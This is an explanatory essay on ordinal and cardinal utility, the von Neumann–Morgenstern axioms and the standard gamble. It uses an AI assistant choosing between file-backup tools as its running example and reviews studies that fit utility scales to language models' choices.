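# Cardinal and ordinal weighting of human preferences for agents that choose under risk

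## Rankings, utility scales and gambles

An agent that acts for a person needs a record of what that person prefers. The simplest kind is an ordinal record, or ranking, which lists the possible results of the agent's actions from best to worst. A cardinal record also shows how much better one result is than another, as a thermometer shows how much warmer one room is than the next. Economists argued over the two for most of the first half of the twentieth century, and designers of AI agents that act for people now face the same choice.

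When each action has one known result, an agent needs only a ranking of the results, since it can take the action whose result ranks highest. A ranking may not be enough when an action can have more than one result. The agent may have to choose between a guaranteed middling result and a gamble with a good chance of the best result and a small chance of the worst, and the order of the three results does not determine which option it prefers.

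### Outcomes, preferences and lotteries

An outcome is a possible result of an action, described in every respect that matters to the preferences at issue. If someone cares only about which drink she gets, "tea" fully describes an outcome. If she also cares about the price, cheap tea and expensive tea are different outcomes, and a ranking that treats them as one leaves out something that matters to her.

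A person prefers outcome A to outcome B, written A ≻ B, if she would take A when she can have either. She is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if she considers them equally good.

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. It need not involve money or a game. For example, a train that arrives on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2 is a lottery. An outcome that is sure to happen is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome, so a person's preferences over lotteries can cover both sure and risky outcomes.

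Suppose an AI assistant is backing up a person's files, and three outcomes are possible. A is a backup finished today, B is a backup finished tomorrow, and C is the loss of the files. The person prefers A to B and B to C. The assistant has two tools. The slow tool gives B for certain. The fast tool gives A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1.

To choose well for the person, the assistant has to know whether having the backup a day sooner is worth a one-in-ten risk of losing the files. Two people with the same ranking can disagree about this. One may have holiday photographs on the disk that she has already copied elsewhere, while the other may have the only draft of a thesis.

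The example is artificial because only one of its tools is risky. An agent working on a real computer issues a command without knowing exactly what will happen. The disk may be fuller than the last reading suggested, the connection may drop halfway, another program may have locked one of the files, or the person may have meant a different folder. The agent could check some of these things, but checking takes time, and the result can be wrong or out of date by the time the agent acts on it. The agent therefore chooses an action with a range of possible outcomes, some likely and some remote, and can hardly ever choose an outcome directly. Even the slow tool would sometimes fail, and calling its result certain means treating that chance as too small to matter.

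The example also supplies the probabilities. In practice the assistant would have to estimate them, perhaps from the logs of earlier backups, and could get them wrong. Even with perfect estimates, it would need to know how the person weighs a day's delay against the loss of her files.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility is a number attached to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the person likes better. How much more the numbers mean depends on the scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. An observer could give the three drinks the utilities 3, 2 and 1. If only the order matters, 100, 0 and −8 would do just as well. Such numbers are called ordinal utilities. They represent only the order of the outcomes, so any change to the numbers that preserves the order also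 preserves their meaning.

Squaring is one such change, provided that all the numbers are positive. (Squaring −8 gives 64, which would move milk up the list.) Suppose the utilities are 6 for tea, 4 for coffee and 1 for milk. Their squares are 36, 16 and 1, which are in the same order, but squaring changes which difference is larger. The step from milk to coffee is 3 before squaring and 15 after, while the step from coffee to tea is 2 before and 20 after. With ordinal utilities it therefore makes no sense to ask which step is bigger.

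The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales have different zeros and degrees of different size, so 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Converting between them does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. It does preserve comparisons of differences, so the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal in Fahrenheit too, at 18 degrees each. A scale is called an interval scale if only its zero and its unit are matters of convention. A ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero, so only its unit is a matter of convention. An arm four times as long as a pencil is four times as long in both centimetres and inches.

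For choice under risk, cardinal utility means utility on an interval scale. Differences between the numbers can be compared, and the numbers are fixed once someone has chosen a zero and a unit. If u is a correct utility scale for a person, then so is v = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other scale is. A utility of 6 for tea and 1 for milk does not make tea six times as good as milk, because shifting the zero changes the ratio.

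Cardinal numbers earn their keep when the agent has to take an average. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For example, it might have to choose between a certain cup of coffee and an even chance of tea or milk. The table compares the two options on the original numbers, on their squares, and on a scale that doubles each original number and adds 3.

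| Scale | Tea | Coffee | Milk | Coffee to tea | Milk to coffee | Even chance of tea or milk | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | Coffee |
| Squared | 36 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 18.5 | Gamble |
| Doubled, plus 3 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Coffee |

The drinks have the same ranking in all three rows, but squaring the utilities reverses the choice between the coffee and the gamble, while doubling them and adding 3 does not. If every utility u(x) becomes a·u(x) + b, the expected utility of each lottery becomes a·EU(L) + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. When a is positive, the lottery that had the higher expected utility still has the higher one.

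Changing the zero and unit is the only kind of change that preserves every choice between gambles. On the original scale, coffee lies three fifths of the way from milk to tea, since (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 3/5, and a new zero and unit leave it there. Squaring the numbers moves it to 15/35, or three sevenths. An agent with the original numbers will give up coffee for a gamble between tea and milk only if the chance of tea is above 0.6, while an agent with the squared numbers will do so if it is above about 0.43. The two agents therefore choose differently when the chance is between those figures. Any change that moves an outcome relative to two others will likewise alter the choice about some gamble.

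Expected utility therefore needs only an interval scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the remaining problem. An observer may freely assign utility 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but some fact about the person must then make the utility of milk −1, say, rather than −7, even though both numbers fit the ranking equally well.

### From measurable utility to rankings and back

People averaged utilities long before anyone had a good account of what determines them. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should average what the prizes are worth to him instead of the sums of money, and he assumed that an extra coin is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Economists still treated utility as a quantity when they rebuilt their subject around it in the 1870s. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* reviews the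 historian Ivan Moscati's book on this period and what followed it. In Moscati's account, the leading figures, William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, shared the physicists' idea that measuring a thing means counting how many times it contains some unit. That idea requires a ratio scale of utility, but none of them found a unit, and nobody could say how to locate the zero.

Early in the twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and others, whom historians call the ordinalists, gave up trying to measure utility. They argued that only people's choices could reliably support claims about it. If someone takes tea when she could have had coffee, an observer may conclude that she ranks tea higher, but no choice between the two could show that she values tea twice as much. Giving up measurement seemed acceptable because economists found that they could derive the main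 results about what consumers buy from rankings alone.

Ordinalism appealed to people partly because of positivism, which dismissed as meaningless any claim that neither proof nor observation could test. Positivism has since lost nearly all its followers, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* grants the ordinalists a serious point: a number in a scientific theory has to represent some non-numerical fact, so anyone who assigns tea a utility of 5 must explain what fact the 5 represents.

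The ordinal view undermined expected utility theory. If any set of numbers that preserves the order is as good as any other, an average of those numbers means nothing, as the squared row of the table shows. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* records that most economists accepted the theory, with some reservations, from the 1870s to the 1910s, but that few still supported it by the early 1940s.

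Pareto sometimes supposed that people can rank transitions between options as well as the options themselves, judging, for instance, that going from milk to coffee is a bigger improvement than going from coffee to tea. Such comparisons go beyond an ordinal scale and, if rich and consistent enough, yield a cardinal one. The Austrian Franz Alt set out the exact conditions for this in 1936. In a working paper for the University of Turin, Moscati argues that cardinal utility in today's sense entered economics through this debate, in the middle of the ordinalist period, and not before it as popular histories claim. The method was weak by the ordinalists' own standard, because a person who chooses only between sure things never has to act on a comparison of two transitions, so an observer has to rely on what she says.

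Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, had already found a way round this in 1926. He looked at choices in which the person does not know what she will get. These depend on both how much she wants the outcomes and how likely she thinks they are, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes his task as separating the two. Ramsey began with a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself, and which she thinks is as likely to be true as false. He could identify such a proposition from her preferences. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, but does not mind whether she gets tea if the proposition is true and coffee if it is false, or the other way round. Then she must think truth and falsity equally likely.

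With a proposition of that sort in hand, utility differences follow from indifference between gambles. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the derivation. Let one gamble yield outcome w if the proposition is true and z if it is false, and let another yield x if it is true and y if it is false. If the person ranks gambles by expected utility and is indifferent between these two, then

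½·u(w) + ½·u(z) = ½·u(x) + ½·u(y).

Cancelling the halves and rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) = u(y) − u(z), so the step in utility from x to w equals the step from z to y. The evidence for this is a disposition to choose, a kind of evidence that even ordinalists accept.

The same reasoning gives milk's utility. If tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0, and the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and an even chance of tea or milk, then the gamble must average 0, so milk's utility is −1. If it were −7, the gamble would average −3 and she would prefer the coffee.

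Economists took little notice of Ramsey's paper. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It was simpler because they took the probabilities as given, like the known odds of a roulette wheel, while Ramsey had to work them out from the person's choices as well. Their theorem lists conditions on preferences between lotteries under which a utility scale exists and is fixed except for its zero and unit. They knew of Pareto's ranking of transitions and offered gambles as a replacement. According to Lenfant, they held that combining outcomes by probability narrows down the admissible scales exactly as much as Pareto's ranking does. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases in which nobody supplies the probabilities.

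Expected utility regained its place in economics over the following decade, though its supporters disagreed for some time about what they had measured. Some thought the new numbers revealed something in the mind, perhaps the strength of preference that Pareto's transitions were meant to capture. By the early 1950s, Milton Friedman, Savage and several others had adopted the view that the numbers were a device for predicting choices between gambles, and that calling them utilities was a convention. The difference matters for a person who hates risk itself. She may turn down an even chance of tea or milk for a sure coffee although, by her own account, coffee is only slightly better than milk. The scale built from her choices will then show a wide gap between coffee and milk where she feels a narrow one. An assistant that has to pick a backup tool for her can use that scale under either view,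 since it has to work out which gamble she would take.

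## How preferences between gambles produce a utility scale

The thesis writer and the owner of the copied photographs rank the outcomes in the same order. Both prefer a backup finished today (A) to one finished tomorrow (B), and both prefer B to losing the files (C). Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.95 and 0 for the thesis writer, and 1, 0.5 and 0 for the photo owner. The slow tool gives B for certain, so its expected utility is 0.95 for the thesis writer and 0.5 for the photo owner. The fast tool gives A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1, so its expected utility is 0.9 for both. The assistant should therefore run the slow tool for the thesis writer and the fast tool for the photo owner.

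An assistant that knew only the rankings would have the same record for both people. Whatever rule it applied to that record, it would treat the two alike, and so it would choose wrongly for one of them. (Few people would run even a one-in-twenty risk of losing a thesis to save a day, so a real thesis writer's utility for B would probably lie much closer to 1. Any figure above 0.9 leads to the same choice.)

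The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, the vNM axioms, then those preferences determine a utility scale, and she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

### The four axioms

Write L ≿ M when a person considers lottery L at least as good as lottery M, which means that she prefers L or is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)M for a gamble that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. L and M may themselves be lotteries, in which case the probabilities multiply out. If the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between the two tools, the person faces

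½(0.9A + 0.1C) + ½B = 0.45A + 0.5B + 0.05C.

The theory treats the coin toss followed by the tool as equivalent to the single lottery on the right. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption, and von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted they had no way to express pleasure in gambling for its own sake.

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both. The owner of the files must prefer one of the tools or consider them equally good. She may not answer that she cannot compare them, even if she has never thought about the gambles involved.

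Transitivity requires that if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N. For example, a hybrid tool might finish today with probability 0.5, finish tomorrow with probability 0.45 and lose the files with probability 0.05. If the thesis writer thinks the slow tool is at least as good as the hybrid, and the hybrid is at least as good as the fast tool, she must also think the slow tool is at least as good as the fast one.

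Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries with L ≻ M ≻ N, there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Suppose an engineer could set the fast tool's failure rate anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. The owner prefers the fast tool at zero, where it is certain to give A, and the slow tool at 100 per cent, where the fast tool is certain to give C. By continuity, there is a rate in between at which the owner does not mind which tool runs. That rate is 5 per cent for the thesis writer and 50 per cent for the photographer. A person who will not accept any risk to her files, however small, to save a day has no such rate, so she violates the axiom.

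Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options leaves the preference between them unchanged, so L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that another program has already finished a backup today, so that the thesis writer gets A whichever tool the assistant picks. The slow option becomes 0.8B + 0.2A, and the fast option becomes 0.92A + 0.08C. If she preferred the slow tool before, she must still prefer it, because the choice of tool matters only if the other program has not run, and in that case she has the same two options as before.

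People often violate independence, even though it sounds hard to deny when stated like that. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the disk has already failed, in which case the files are lost with either tool. The slow option is now 0.5B + 0.5C and the fast option is 0.45A + 0.55C. Someone who chose the slow tool because it was safe may well switch to the fast one, reasoning that her files are in serious danger anyway and a 55 per cent chance of losing them is hardly worse than 50. The French economist Maurice Allais drew attention to similar choices in 1953. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) credits the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with influential work showing that people systematically depart from the axioms.

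Defenders of independence consider the switch a mistake. If the disk is intact, the person will wish that the assistant had picked the slow tool, and if it has failed, the choice made no difference. Critics answer that certainty has value in itself, and that an even chance of disk failure removes it. Defenders can reply that "a backup tomorrow, with no worry in the meantime" is a different outcome from "a backup tomorrow", which saves the axiom by redescribing the outcomes.

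### From the axioms to a scale

The proof works by comparing everything with gambles between the best outcome and the worst. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the person is not indifferent among all of them. Let G(p) be the gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the backup example, G(0.9) is the fast tool.

A higher p makes a gamble better. For example, G(0.95) and G(0.9) both give the best outcome with probability at least 0.9 and the worst with probability at least 0.05. They differ only in the remaining 0.05, which goes to the best outcome in G(0.95) and to the worst in G(0.9). By independence, the shared part doesn't affect the person's preference, so she prefers G(0.95) because she prefers the best outcome to the worst.

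For any outcome x, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which she is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. There is only one such p, because she prefers gambles with a higher chance of the best outcome. We define u(x) as this probability. The best outcome has u = 1 and the worst has u = 0, and for the thesis writer u(B) = 0.95.

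The thesis writer is indifferent between x and G(u(x)), so by independence she is also indifferent when G(u(x)) replaces x inside a larger lottery. The hybrid tool gives B with probability 0.45. Replacing B with her equivalent gamble splits that 0.45 into 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275 of A and 0.0225 of C. Adding the tool's original 0.5 chance of A brings the probability of A to 0.9275, so she finds the hybrid tool exactly as good as G(0.9275).

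The same substitution works for every lottery. If L gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

L ~ G(p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)).

The number inside the brackets is the expected utility of L. Any two lotteries can therefore be replaced by equivalent gambles between the same best and worst outcomes, and the gamble with the higher chance of the best outcome is better. By transitivity, the original lotteries rank in the same order. The table applies this result to the three tools.

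| Tool | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected utility, thesis writer | Expected utility, photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9275 | 0.725 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two people rank the outcomes the same way but rank the tools in opposite orders. A third person whose utility for B was exactly 0.9 would be indifferent between the slow and the fast tool, and would prefer the hybrid to both because its expected utility would be 0.905.

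The proof derives expected utility without assuming that people average anything. It replaces each outcome in a lottery with a chance of the best outcome that the person considers equally good, then adds these chances, weighting each by the probability of the outcome it replaces. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome that the person would accept in exchange for the lottery.

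Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are numbers, which can always be put in order. Independence holds because mixing in the same third lottery shrinks both expected utilities by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, which preserves their order. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture passes through every value between those of the two lotteries as the chance of the better one rises from 0 to 1. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses the term "representation theorem" for results showing that behaviour meets certain axioms if and only if some objective accounts for it.

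The scale from 0 to 1 is a convenience, since 0 and 1 could be any two numbers in the right order. Suppose v is another set of utilities whose averages also rank every lottery as the person does. She is indifferent between x and G(u(x)), so v must give both the same value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(best) + (1 − u(x))·v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)]·u(x) + v(worst).

Every rival scale v therefore equals a·u + b, where a is the difference between v's values for the best and worst outcomes, and b is v's value for the worst outcome. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, it changes the unit and the zero point.

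A single utility, or a single difference between utilities, therefore means nothing by itself. The ratio of two differences is meaningful because it is the same on every correct scale. Subtracting one utility from another cancels b, and dividing one difference by another cancels a. For the thesis writer, the step from B up to A is 0.05 and the step from C up to B is 0.95, a ratio of 1 to 19. She will therefore give up a sure backup tomorrow for a gamble between A and C only if the odds of A are better than 19 to 1. The photographer's ratio is 1 to 1, so he asks only for better than even odds.

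### What the utilities mean

The theorem does not show that the thesis writer would feel the loss of her files nineteen times as strongly as a day's delay, because nothing in the proof refers to feelings. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the word "utility" in a new sense. Earlier economists had used it to mean an amount of satisfaction, while the new numbers summarized which gambles a person would take, and the two need not agree. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Savage gave a similar warning in the same year, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the cardinal character of their scale had any normative significance.

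Someone who is averse to risk itself, like the coffee drinker who turned down the gamble on tea, can satisfy all four axioms even though her vNM utility differs from her strength of feeling. Let g be her felt value for each outcome, and let φ be any strictly increasing function. If she ranks lotteries by the average of φ(g), she obeys the axioms, and her vNM utility is φ(g). Suppose her felt value is 0 for C, 0.85 for B and 1 for A, and φ raises 0.85 to 0.95 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. She then chooses the slow tool, although the fast one has a higher average felt value. Reading vNM utility as strength of feeling assumes that φ is a straight line, but the axioms don't determine its shape.

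Some economists have nevertheless defended a close connection. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, held that the cardinal utilities of welfare economics and of risk-taking rest on the same principle, and attributed differences between the two sets of numbers to circumstances such as the irrationality of gamblers. A defender can argue that only how much the outcomes matter could justify turning down a gamble. On this view, if a cautious person dreads losing her files, the dread belongs in her felt value for C, and counting it again as dislike of risk counts it twice. An opponent can reply that a person may reasonably care about how spread out her possible outcomes are, as well as how good each one would be.

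Choices between gambles cannot settle this dispute, because both sides predict the same choices. That would take other evidence, such as the judgments about transitions that Pareto had in mind. If choices are the only evidence, Ellsberg's position is safer. The dispute matters more when an agent has to weigh one person's utilities against another's.

An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating any utilities. Suppose an assistant follows the rule "run the fast tool unless its failure rate is above 5 per cent". Its choices between the two tools are those of an expected-utility maximiser with u(B) = 0.95, although no such number appears in its code. A program that computes expected utilities may still break the axioms if it makes arithmetic errors or if its estimates change with the wording of the question. The axioms also don't determine which outcomes the agent values. Andrews points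 out that a system could act on a consistent set of beliefs and utilities even if both were terrible.

Choices supply less evidence about continuity than about some other axioms. Andrews notes that continuity has no content for a finite set of options. Suppose a person has turned down risks to her files of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a million. A utility for B of 0.9999999 explains all three refusals, so her choices don't contradict continuity, even if she would refuse any risk, however small. To find that out, an observer would have to rely on her word or on knowledge of how she decides.

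A related difficulty is that whether preferences are transitive depends on what counts as an outcome. Someone might swap the slow tool for the hybrid, the hybrid for the fast tool, and the fast tool for the slow one, preferring what she gets each time. If outcomes differ only in the date of the backup and whether the files survive, her preferences violate transitivity. But if an outcome is a complete history, including her earlier swaps, the slow tool after three swaps is a different option from the slow tool at the start, and her preferences no longer form a cycle.

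If outcomes are complete histories, any behaviour fits some utility scale. One such scale gives utility 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to all others. The agent's actual behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. Even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility in this sense. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies which differences between outcomes count. The defender who rescued independence by adding "no worry in the meantime" to the outcome used some of this freedom to choose which differences count, and a theory that always allowed such additions would be compatible with any choice.

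### Giving up an axiom

An agent whose preferences violate one of the axioms may not have a single utility scale. Each axiom a designer drops allows a different kind of agent.

Without independence, an agent can choose using only its ranking of outcomes. For example, it can judge each lottery by its median outcome, the one at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome, reach one half. Such an agent picks the fast tool, whose median is A, over the slow tool, whose median is B. Suppose there is now a 45 per cent chance that the disk has already failed. The slow option gives B with probability 0.55, so its median is still B. The fast option gives A with probability 0.495 and C with probability 0.505, so its median drops to C. The agent switches to the slow tool, although the added chance of failure is the same for both. Some other theories that give up independence keep a utility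 scale but combine it with the probabilities in a different way.

Without continuity, an agent can have strict priorities. Suppose an agent compares the risk to the files first, and considers speed only when the risks are equal. It prefers the slow tool to the fast tool at every failure rate above zero. On a utility scale with 1 for A and 0 for C, the utility of B would have to exceed 0.9, 0.99 and every other number below 1, so it would have to be at least 1. But the agent prefers A to B, so the utility of B would also have to be below 1. No single utility scale can represent these preferences, though Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that such an agent can have several utilities that it consults in a fixed order.

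Someone with incomplete preferences may be unable to compare a day's delay with letting a company she distrusts store a copy of her files, without considering them equally good. Under suitable versions of the other axioms, a set of utility scales can represent her preferences, and she prefers one lottery to another when every scale in the set ranks it higher. Philosophers have defended completeness with money-pump arguments, which try to show that an agent without it can accept a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. Giving up transitivity is more drastic, since an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no ranking of the three.

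### Tests on language models

Experiments can test whether an existing AI system obeys the axioms. The best-known attempt on large language models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Center for AI Safety. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Each question asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers put each pair to the model twenty times, ten in each order, because some models favoured one letter regardless of what it stood for.

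They then fitted utilities to the answers with a model from psychology named after Louis Thurstone. It treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and gives the chance that the language model picks x over y as

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. For a given spread, a nearly unanimous preference implies a wide gap between the means and a wavering one a narrow gap. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models from 2024, predicted 92.0 per cent of choices that they had kept out of the fitting. The same procedure applied to random answers predicted 50.3 per cent.

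High accuracy on choices between sure outcomes shows only that a model has a fairly stable ranking. To test expected utility, the researchers also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They used the model's choices to fit a utility to each lottery, treating it as another outcome, and compared that utility with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The difference between the two was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (correlation −0.874).

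Other lotteries left the probabilities unstated. For example, a model might have to value a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, and Mazeika and colleagues compared that value with its utilities for victories by individual candidates. They found the same tendency in these lotteries, with a weaker correlation of −0.676.

These correlations describe a trend across models from 2024 or earlier. They do not show that any model satisfied independence or continuity, which the researchers did not test separately. The method derives its scale from how often a model picks one outcome over another, whereas the vNM theorem derives its scale from which gambles an agent accepts. The lottery test therefore compares two scales that could differ even in a perfectly consistent agent. If an agent always made the same choice between the same two options, all its frequencies would be 0 or 1 and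 would show only the order of its options. A small error is still informative, because the two scales are unlikely to match by accident, but a large error would not prove that a model had broken an axiom.

When a model keeps answering "A" even after the two options are swapped, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how it expresses indifference when it has to choose. They support this by showing that the utilities fit much better when answers are averaged over both orders. However, with only two permitted answers, they cannot distinguish a model that ranks the options equally from one that does not rank them at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about completeness in the theorem's sense.

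Critics have focused on the wording of the questions. One reran part of the study with the released code to test how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini weighed the lives of people from different countries and religions. The original questions asked the models to compare saving one group from a terminal illness with saving another, without stating what would happen to the group not chosen. When each option stated who would live and who would die, both models showed much weaker preferences between the groups. The lead author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but he conceded that the models have no single utility function for all settings.

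In the study's own checks on wording, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and long stretches of unrelated program code. But when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid, the correlation can stay high even if the ratio between two neighbouring steps changes a good deal. Choices under risk depend on those ratios, so the criticism still holds on this point. The rerun did not involve lotteries, so it is unknown whether the lottery results would hold under a similar change of wording.

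Another objection is that a model's answers to a questionnaire may have little to do with how it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models by the same method, and the utilities again predicted the models' choices well, with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as competitions in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Blind judges compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for low-ranked ones, and preferred those for the high-ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not distinguishable from chance.

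The models had room to improve, since the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort. Zhou and Ackerman used no explicit lotteries, but a competition is a gamble in which better work raises the chance of winning the prize. If the fitted utilities had guided the models' effort as well as their answers, a better prize should have led to better work. The result counts against using questionnaire utilities to predict how a model will act in other settings, but it does not show that the models would choose inconsistently when asked to pick between gambles.

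Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms with a set of questions for each, and scored models by the share of their decisions that complied. Across several families and sizes, models that reasoned in writing before answering complied more than models that answered immediately. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes a similar earlier result, in which models chose almost rationally when they wrote out their reasoning, but noisily when they did not, sometimes ignoring the probabilities altogether. However, Tak and colleagues set the models a clear goal in some questions and gave looser guidance in others. Compliance on a question with a set goal shows only that a model can pursue that goal consistently, not that it has a stable scale of its own. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes deriving utilities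 directly from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, but its list of axioms omits independence, which the proof above requires.

Tak and colleagues also tested how a small reasoning model, Qwen3, chose between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds when given no instructions about risk. It switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout overtook the sure sum, as if each extra dollar were worth the same as the last. Fear-inducing prompts stopped it gambling almost entirely, so its willingness to gamble depended heavily on the context.

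Maximizing expected dollars satisfies the vNM axioms, but so does maximizing the expected value of any other increasing function of dollars, and Bernoulli's poor gambler had good reason to use a different one. A model that values every dollar equally would prefer a 10 per cent chance of $100 to a sure $5, and a 10 per cent chance of $100,000 to a sure $5,000. Someone who needs the $5,000 for rent might prefer the sure payment. If she does, an assistant that fell back on its own default would make the wrong choice for her, even though its choices were consistent.

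## Measuring one person's scale from their answers

So far the backup example has assumed that the thesis writer's utility for a backup finished tomorrow is 0.95. An assistant working for a real person would have to find that number, and few people could name it if asked. The assistant could instead ask the person to choose between gambles, look at how reliably they pick one outcome over another, or ask what they would pay. These methods can give different numbers for the same person.

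### The standard gamble

The standard gamble uses a series of questions to find u(B), the lowest chance of the best outcome that the thesis writer would accept in place of a sure B. The assistant offers her the slow tool or a fast tool whose failure rate it can vary. She takes the slow tool when the failure rate is 50, 25, 12.5 and then 6.25 per cent, but takes the fast tool at 3.125 per cent. She then takes the fast tool at about 4.7 per cent and the slow one at 5.5 per cent. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow u(B) to between 0.945 and 0.953.

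Health economists value illnesses in the same way, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. They ask people to compare, say, 20 years with back pain to a gamble between 20 years of full health and immediate death. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) used a series of four choices for each condition, because people answer more consistently when they choose between options than when they name the probability themselves.

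Very cautious people are hard to place on such a scale. A real thesis writer might refuse any risk above one in 10,000, which puts u(B) at 0.9999. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* derives utilities from standard gambles, and those of several good states can be so close to 1 that rounding errors make them look equal. It therefore calculates on a scale that runs from death to the next-worst state and converts the results afterwards. This fixes the rounding problem, but the person still has to imagine a risk of one in 10,000 and tell it apart from one in 1,000.

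### Distorted probabilities and losses

Reading the answer as a utility assumes that the thesis writer gives a 5 per cent risk a weight of exactly 5 per cent. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose, replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). People typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

Suppose her true utility for B is 0.95, but she weights a 2 per cent risk of losing the files as if it were 5 per cent. She will then be indifferent at a failure rate of 2 per cent, and the assistant will record u(B) as 0.98. If a fast tool with a failure rate of 3 per cent becomes available, the assistant will compare 0.98 with 0.97 and run the slow tool. The fast tool is better by her own utilities, at 0.97 against 0.95.

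Prospect theory also holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses count for more. In a standard gamble the sure outcome often acts as the reference point. The thesis writer then sees A as a gain of 1 − u(B) and C as a loss of u(B). If losses count λ times as much as gains, and p is the chance of A, she is indifferent when

w⁺(p)·(1 − u(B)) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u(B),

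where w⁺ and w⁻ are her decision weights for gains and losses. Solving for u(B) gives the correction that Lipman and colleagues applied:

u(B) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)).

This reduces to u(B) = p when there is no distortion and λ is 1. The median λ among the 97 students in their analysis was 2. If the thesis writer has that λ and weighs probabilities correctly, her answer of 0.95 implies a utility of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.905. The hybrid tool's expected utility is then 0.907, slightly higher than the slow tool's, so the assistant should run the hybrid tool instead.

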